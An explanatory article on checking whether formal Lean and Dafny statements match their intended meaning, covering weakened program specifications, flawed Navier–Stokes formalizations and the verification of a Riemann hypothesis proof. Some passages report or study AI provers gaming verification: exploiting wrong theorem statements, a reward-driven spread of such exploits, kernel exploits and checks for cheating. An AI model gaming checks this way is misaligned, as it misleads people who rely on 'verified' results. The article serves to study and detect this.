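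The model probably left out postconditions because the example in its prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original method, had none. The omissions therefore don't show that it weakened its specifications to get them accepted. Most of the programs were also correct, and on HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. But the verdict "verified" was very little evidence that any of them was correct, and a reader who took it as proof would have been misled.

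The last column also undercounts meaningful specifications. A postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" can be right without using any separate definition. Conversely, the `MaxCorrect` example would pass this test because its postcondition uses a definition, even though that definition is bad.

Vempaty and colleagues ran into a problem closer to real weakening in their own system, which does ask for a separate specification. Before releasing it, they found that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted had postconditions that didn't use that specification, or had no postconditions at all. They caution that this figure can't be confirmed without the original records. They then made the system reject such components, and all 18,008 components it has delivered since then pass the new check.

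Yet some of the resulting programs were still wrong. The researchers translated them into the programming language Rust and ran hidden tests, which the system had not seen:

| Tasks | Programs with every component verified | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

A weak specification is one explanation for a failure here. A faulty translation into Rust, an error in the code that connects the program to the tests, or a mistake in the tests would look the same.

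Vempaty and colleagues also checked the specifications. They used VeriContest, a benchmark of programming problems with a tool that turns a postcondition into a runnable test and checks whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. They applied the benchmark's full set of checks to 1,316 programs that Dafny had verified and that had also passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) passed every check. Since all the programs had passed those tests, most of the other 781 presumably failed because the precondition or postcondition didn't match the task. This is better evidence of inadequate specifications than the failed tests are, because a correct program can pass the tests even if its specification would have allowed a wrong one.

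Supplying the specification prevents the model from weakening it, but tests are still needed. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark of 250 competition problems with formal specifications already written, and found that passing verification and passing the tests still measure different things.

### Accident, selection and intent

A prover can benefit from a wrong statement by accident, as Aristotle did with Erdős 124. In the DeepSeek case, the small model wrote its proofs without reasoning in words, so there is no record of a plan, and a reward for every accepted proof is enough to explain why the pattern spread. The OpenAI agent that wrote two exploits for Lean's equality test was deliberately looking for faults, because people had set it to do so. The Collatz "disproof" shows signs of selection, but does not establish whether there was intent behind it.

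The 63% figure applies to a system that finds a fault by chance. A model that can read the kernel's source code, or a public report of a recent bug, doesn't need a million random attempts, so the one-in-a-million rate no longer applies. Similarly, for wrong theorem statements, the formula's q is the chance that an ordinary attempt proves a wrong statement, and it rises if the prover looks for the flaw first.

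Experiments could show whether training has taught a prover to look for flaws better than inspecting finished proofs could. One experiment would give the prover flawed statements that also have a short honest proof, such as a simple inequality with an unnoticed contradiction among its hypotheses. An honest prover would have no reason to use the contradiction, since the direct proof is just as easy. If the prover used the contradiction more often after training than before, training would have taught it to look for flaws.

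## How to check that a statement says what was meant

A prover that is good at finding flaws in theorem statements is also useful to honest people, who can run it on a statement before anyone relies on the theorem. Much automatic review works this way, and it can show that a statement is wrong but not that it is right.

### Why a kernel can't do it

A library author might want to record that truncated subtraction never gives a negative number. The `Nat` version of `no_overdraft` is the natural way to write this, and it is faithful for that purpose. For the programmer at the bank, the same text is a misformalization. The kernel receives the same term in both cases, so it must give the same verdict. A program can tell the two cases apart only if it also receives the intended meaning as input.

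A program can compare the formal statement S with other formal objects, such as its negation, a second formalization, a known theorem or a list of examples. If the comparison fails, there is a mistake somewhere, but S can pass and still be wrong in a way the comparison didn't test. A language model can also read the intended claim in prose, but its verdict is a judgment and can be mistaken.

### Statements that claim too much

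A statement that is stronger than intended is often false, in which case a program may be able to refute it. The easiest way is to try small values. For the integer version of `no_overdraft`, a program that counts up from zero finds a counterexample on its second try, with a balance of 0 and a withdrawal of 1. This works well when the variables are numbers and a computer can evaluate every condition, but badly for statements about groups or topological spaces, as in the scan of ProofNet.

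A prover that tries to prove the negation of S can find counterexamples that testing small numbers would miss, such as the trivial subgroup or a function that is zero everywhere. If it succeeds, S is false. If P is a textbook theorem, S must then be the wrong statement. If P is an open problem, P might be false too, so somebody has to check whether the counterexample also refutes P. This was quick in the Collatz case, because the conjecture is only about positive numbers and the counterexample was zero.

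*Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), a forum thread, records how Lean users refuted a formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem in January 2026. The version came from a public repository of Millennium Prize problems and stated that either smooth solutions always exist or they can break down. Tomas Skrivan noticed that the first alternative required a solution's end time, a real number, to equal infinity. No real number is infinite, so Mirek Olšák refuted this alternative with a four-line proof. To refute the second, he took an arbitrary solution, shrank its region of space to the empty set and extended its end time by one unit. Every equation holds on an empty region, so this counted as a longer-lasting solution, and therefore no solution counted as breaking down.

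The second flaw arose because whoever wrote the file misunderstood Lean. They had given the region a default value and apparently thought that nobody could choose another. Olšák remarked that the group had found three flaws before looking at the deep mathematics. Fixing those three would not have made the statement trustworthy, since a file with that many shallow mistakes probably has others.

Unlike a refutation, a warning about a suspicious subtraction or division is not conclusive, and reviewers waste time on the harmless ones. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' filter for false positives cut one set of warnings by about a third, from 427 to 277, but a reviewer still has to read those that remain.

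### Statements that claim too little

Refutation is no help with a vacuous or weak statement, because such statements are usually true. To test for vacuity, a reviewer can replace the conclusion with `False` and run a prover on the result. If the prover succeeds, the hypotheses contradict one another, as in `periodic_word`. If it fails, it may just have missed the contradiction. A single example that satisfies all the hypotheses settles the question. For the sorting theorem with its bounds in the right order, a list with one element is enough:

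```
example : ∃ l : List ℕ, 1 ≤ l.length ∧ l.length ≤ 64 :=
  ⟨[0], by simp⟩
```

With the bounds swapped, no list could take the place of `[0]`.

An example of this kind shows that the hypotheses don't contradict each other, but they may still be too restrictive. If someone adds `n < 10` to Goldbach's conjecture, n = 4 still satisfies every hypothesis, yet the theorem now covers only 4, 6 and 8. An example from the cases that make the claim difficult is a better test. For the triangle inequality, one such example is x = 1 and y = −1, which the two unwanted hypotheses exclude.

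Another test for weakness is to *use* the statement. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every whole number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Subtract 2 if the number is even or 3 if it is odd, and what remains is an even number above 2, which the conjecture splits into two primes. A reviewer can write this short argument in Lean with S as an assumption. If S lacks `q.Prime`, the argument fails at the end, because one of the three numbers need not be prime. Here is how the tests do on four of the slips in the Goldbach statement:

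| Slip | Small counterexample | Contradictory hypotheses | Three-primes argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hypothesis `n.Prime` | None | Yes | Fails |
| No `q.Prime` | None | No | Fails |
| `p - q` in place of `p + q` | None known | No | Fails |
| No `2 < n` | 0 and 2 | No | Works |

The derivation catches the three slips that lose part of the conjecture, and the search for counterexamples catches the one that adds too much, so both tests are needed. A failed derivation is weaker evidence than a counterexample, since the person or prover attempting it may have got stuck. The derivation also tests only the parts of S that it uses.

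### Examples, second versions and translations

A reviewer can test a program's specification on particular outputs. Given the input [3, 1, 3], a correct specification of sorting accepts [1, 3, 3] and rejects [], [0, 0, 0] and [1, 3]. The first version of `Sorts`, which only required ascending order, accepts all four. The test needs wrong outputs because a specification that accepted everything would pass any test made only of correct ones. VeriContest, the benchmark that Vempaty and colleagues used, automates this test.

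Working through small examples can also expose mistakes in mathematical definitions. CombiBench's early definition of the red points, which should be the midpoints of pairs of different points, gives three red points for two points instead of one, because it also pairs each point with itself. Working out that example would have revealed the mistake. Checking examples won't catch wrong outputs that nobody thought of, and a reviewer who has misunderstood the task will choose examples that confirm the misunderstanding.

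Two people can also formalize a claim separately and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If the versions are not equivalent, at least one is wrong, but equivalent versions may still share a mistake. For example, two people who worked from the two papers in which Erdős left out his hypothesis would both leave it out, and Lean would confirm that their versions are equivalent.

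An equivalence proof is informative mainly while both statements are unproved, because any two proved theorems can be derived from each other in Lean. Until 20 November 2026, a proof that a formal statement was equivalent to Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis was good evidence that the statement expressed the hypothesis correctly. Now anyone can prove this equivalence for any proved statement by citing Alpöge's theorem. To get useful evidence from such a proof, a reviewer has to work in a library without that theorem or allow only short proofs that unfold the definitions.

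In *back-translation*, a language model sees only the Lean text and describes it in English, and a person compares the description with the original claim. This can reveal swapped quantifiers or a stray variable to somebody who doesn't read Lean. But ordinary English doesn't show which kind of subtraction the Lean text uses. A natural translation of the `Nat` theorem is "the balance minus the withdrawal is never negative", which is what the bank meant. The model may also recognize a famous theorem from its name and give the textbook version. Removing names and comments first removes that hint, and asking the model for the type of every subtraction and division supplies the information that English leaves out.

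Asking a model to review statements it wrote itself is an even weaker check, because the model is likely to repeat any misunderstanding it had when writing them. In a project on statistical learning theory, three wrong statements survived repeated AI self-review.

### Expert reading

A person who knows both the subject and Lean can compare S with P directly. They look up every definition in the statement, check the type of each number, and check what each function returns where it is mathematically undefined. Careful reviewers still miss errors, and some statements in the *Annals of Mathematics* dataset needed correction even after review by hand.

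The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib make this reading a condition of accepting a claim. According to Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, Mathlib's maintainers have checked the library's statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. For a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, a Lean expert has to confirm that the formal version matches the claim. The guide also warns about a beginner's mistake that is easier to make than it sounds:

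```
def claim : Prop := 2 + 2 = 5
```

Lean accepts this line because it only names a proposition and doesn't assert that the proposition is true. Someone could likewise define a long, impressive proposition that has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove it.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorems

The official Navier–Stokes problem has many conditions, and a formal statement has to get all of them right. The description of OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the public repository with the Lean proof, lists two theorems, each for every positive viscosity (the fluid's internal friction). In the first, the fluid fills all of three-dimensional space, and for some smooth initial flow and some smooth force, no smooth flow with bounded kinetic energy lasts for all time. The second is about flows that are periodic in space and has no condition on energy.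 OpenAI identifies the two theorems with alternatives C and D of the official problem.

Both alternatives have the form "there are an initial flow and a force that meet certain conditions, such that no solution meets certain others". Dropping a condition on the initial flow or the force makes the theorem weaker, because there are more flows or forces to choose from. Adding a condition on the solution also makes it weaker, because the proof has fewer solutions to exclude. The January formalization required a solution's end time to be infinite in a way that no solution could satisfy. If it had defined breakdown simply as the absence of such a solution, a few lines would have proved the formal statement without solving the actual problem.

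The conditions on the initial flow and the force prevent similar tricks. An incompressible fluid has zero *divergence*, which means that as much fluid flows into any small region as flows out. If the Lean statement didn't require this of the initial flow, a prover could choose one with nonzero divergence. No solution could start from that flow, because a solution must have zero divergence from the first instant, so the theorem would be trivial. The force must be smooth for a similar reason. The Navier–Stokes equation expresses the force in terms of the flow and the pressure, so if both of those are smooth, the force must be too. If the statement allowed a force with a sudden jump, the theorem would again be trivial, because no smooth solution could produce that force.

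One of these traps, a mistake in the conditions on the initial flow, can't affect OpenAI's proof. OpenAI explains that its fluid starts at rest, and a flow that is zero everywhere satisfies all of those conditions. The conditions on the force therefore deserve the closest reading.

Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, a separate Lean formalization of all four alternatives, labels each condition with its number in Fefferman's official text, which makes the comparison much easier. The force and all its derivatives must fade faster than any power of distance and time. In alternative C, the solution must also have bounded energy, which agrees with OpenAI's description.

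Google DeepMind's notes also cover Mathlib's convention that a function's derivative is zero wherever the function isn't differentiable. Under this convention, a jagged flow could count as having zero divergence, but that does no harm here because another condition requires the flow to be smooth.

The Clay Institute has also corrected the official text to require the pressure to be periodic in the periodic alternatives. Google DeepMind's version includes this correction, but a formalization of the uncorrected text would state a different theorem.

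OpenAI's repository includes instructions for using Comparator, so an outsider can review a short challenge file instead of the whole proof. The repository's description is consistent with C and D as far as it goes, but it omits how fast the force must fade, so a reviewer has to look for that condition in the Lean text.

The dispute over the force arises because alternatives A and B of the official problem, which say that smooth solutions always exist, set the force to zero, while C and D allow a force. C is therefore not the negation of A, and both could be true. Fluids might always flow smoothly without a force, even if some carefully chosen smooth force makes a fluid blow up. A proof of C that relies on such a force would satisfy the rules but leave A open.

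Press reports were unclear about this. Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem* said that the prize specifies the unforced version, which is true only of A and B. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treated as open whether a blow-up with a force meets the official formulation, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of how the company rated its own result. That inference is weak, because OpenAI says in the same announcement that the proof resolves the prize problem.

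Better evidence comes from Fefferman, who wrote the wording of the Navier–Stokes problem and accepts a solution that follows it literally. He told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved". Erdős's other paper, by contrast, showed that he had meant something different from the wording in the catalogue of his problems.

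The smoothness requirement was also hard to meet. According to Quanta Magazine, Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had earlier built singular solutions by adding up infinitely many layers. The force for each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, so their result did not meet the prize criteria. If the Lean statement had omitted the word "smooth", it would have left out the hardest part of the problem.

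A blow-up without any force would satisfy both sides. On 20 November 2026, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge posted a 79-page paper that claims to prove that one exists. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released the numerical calculation on which the proof depends. The paper's statement is not in doubt, but whether its proof is valid remains an open question.

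### The Riemann hypothesis in one line

Alpöge's other announcement that day had a statement that Mathlib already contained. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran a large set of checks on the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Mathlib's definition, which amounts to this once its conditions are reordered:

```
∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
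  riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The *zeta function* takes a complex number s and returns another. The definition says that if zeta is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The hypothesis excludes the negative even numbers because zeta is known to be 0 there. Zeta has no value at 1, but Lean still returns one, and the condition `s ≠ 1` makes that value irrelevant.

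The number conventions that caused errors in other statements don't affect this one. Since s is complex, Lean calculates −2(n + 1) with complex numbers, and the result is not cut off at zero. The real part of s is a real number, so `1 / 2` means one half and is not rounded down to 0. The hypotheses can also all be true at once, because zeta has known nontrivial zeros, the first with an imaginary part of about 14.13.

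That leaves `riemannZeta`, where a mistake would be harder to see. When the real part of s is above 1, zeta is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Elsewhere the sum doesn't converge, and mathematicians extend the function in the only way that keeps it differentiable at every complex number except 1. If somebody used the sum everywhere instead, the function would be 0 at s = 0, because Mathlib gives the value 0 to a sum that doesn't converge. The real part of 0 is not 1/2, so the formal hypothesis would be false and no sound checker would accept a proof. It would be more dangerous to define the function as 1 wherever the sum doesn't converge. Zeta has no zeros where the sum converges, so this function would have none at all, and the hypothesis would be vacuous and easy to prove.

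A reader can exclude both mistakes without studying how Mathlib constructs the function. Mathlib has a theorem that `riemannZeta` equals the sum when the real part of s is above 1, and another that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties away from 1, so the two theorems determine every value of `riemannZeta` except the one at 1.

Using a definition to prove known results also gives evidence that it is correct. Loeffler and Stoll formalized the zeta function together with a larger family, the L-functions of Dirichlet characters, and in the same project proved a famous result, Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A seriously wrong definition would probably have blocked the proof.

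### The four criteria

The four criteria that the Lean and Mathlib communities applied to Alpöge's proof, and which the Xena post had set out on 12 November, correspond to the links in the chain behind the word "verified":

| Criterion | Link it supports |
|---|---|
| 1. The statement is correct | S means P |
| 2. The library compiles | None directly, but it connects the published source to the exported proof |
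| 3. The code proves the correct statement | The S that the checker checked is the S that people read |
| 4. The proof is valid | S follows from the axioms |

The first criterion depends on people reading Mathlib's definition and the theorems about zeta. The other three are jobs for programs.

The third criterion relies on a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Jason Rute had asked for such files in a Zulip thread in December 2025 because they give provers a clear target. Sutherland's challenge contained five statements, including the Riemann hypothesis, and con-leche's comparison tool confirmed that the solution proved all five. He also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had changed the definition of zeta in the copy of Mathlib that the proof used. His export of the challenge was identical to one that other people had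 published.

For the fourth criterion, Sutherland confirmed that the five theorems use only the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the exported proof in just under 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche, one of the verified checkers, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, though five of them needed a higher step limit. Two older versions of the verified checkers stopped without a verdict because they didn't support one inductive type in the proof, which a newer con-leche could handle. Lean's official kernel was still checking the export when Sutherland last updated his page on the evening of 20 November. According to the Lean community, it had accepted the proof by the next day.

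The second criterion is less important than it looks, because anyone with Lean installed can download Sutherland's export and check it without compiling Alpöge's code. Compilation still guards against ordinary mistakes, such as leaving the main theorem in a file that the build never reaches. It also shows that the human-readable source produces the proof that the checkers accepted, which matters to mathematicians who want to learn from that source.

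Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs. That covers the fourth criterion but not the first. If Mathlib had defined the zeta function wrongly, the Riemann hypothesis would still be open even if every checker worked perfectly.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. This connection is less of a concern because his report is not the only evidence. He published logs and digital fingerprints of the files, and dozens of other people reproduced the same export.

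Rute had predicted this kind of effort in the January thread. He wasn't worried about exploits in a Lean proof of a Millennium problem, because the community would quickly reduce the proof to real mathematics or to "trivial broken Lean". He worried more about smaller theorems that nobody would examine so closely.

### How much a person still has to read

A *declaration* is a definition, theorem or axiom in Lean's records. The con-leche checker accepted 1,468,418 declarations in Alpöge's full proof, but the separate export of the five statements has only 51,692. More than 96% of the declarations are therefore needed only for the proof, and nobody has to read them to know what Alpöge proved.

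Even 51,692 declarations are far more than anyone will read, but a reader checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis needs to read fewer. The count covers four theorems besides the Riemann hypothesis, and it includes many lemmas, which the reader can skip. The lemmas are there because a definition in Lean can contain proofs (for example, that a construction makes sense), and the export has to include everything those proofs use. Sutherland gives no separate count of definitions.

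Because the two theorems determine the zeta function, a reader can also skip most of its construction. That leaves the short definition, the two theorem statements and the ordinary notions of complex numbers, powers, infinite sums and derivatives. Few readers will examine Mathlib's definitions of these notions. They trust them because thousands of other theorems use the same definitions, so a mistake would probably have caused trouble elsewhere first. This is reasonable, but it relies on the library's users rather than its kernel to catch mistakes.

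The stronger results need more care. One is the analogous statement for all Dirichlet L-functions, often called the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland specifies that the name here covers only those functions, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that broader conjectures about other L-functions remain open. A headline that omits this restriction overstates what Lean checked, even though the formal statement is right.

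Fermat's Last Theorem is at the other extreme. With its definitions unfolded, Mathlib's statement amounts to this:

```
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ,
  a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. It has no subtraction that could return zero instead of a negative number, no division and no function with an undefined value. Someone who has never used Lean can check it in a few minutes and test it on small numbers.

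Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In a technical report, Anthropic says Claude agents wrote the proof in eleven days and the people involved wrote no Lean except the one-line goal. The agents also wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's.

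This isn't worrying, because readers don't have to rely on those intermediate statements. Suppose an agent had defined an elliptic curve incorrectly. Either the later steps would have failed, or the proof would have worked despite the wrong definition. In both cases, an accepted proof of the last line proves Fermat's Last Theorem, as long as the checker is sound. Comparator confirmed that the last line matches Mathlib's statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician already leading a project to formalize the theorem, then looked for another kind of cheating. He asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and it flagged roughly 100 out of 13 million.

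A conventional proof of the Riemann hypothesis would give people a reason to believe it that doesn't depend on any formal statement. *Understanding AI* reports that mathematicians are working through a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. According to unwire.hk, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft that explains the mathematics in Alpöge's proof. The Clay Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Before the institute considers awarding the prize, its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.
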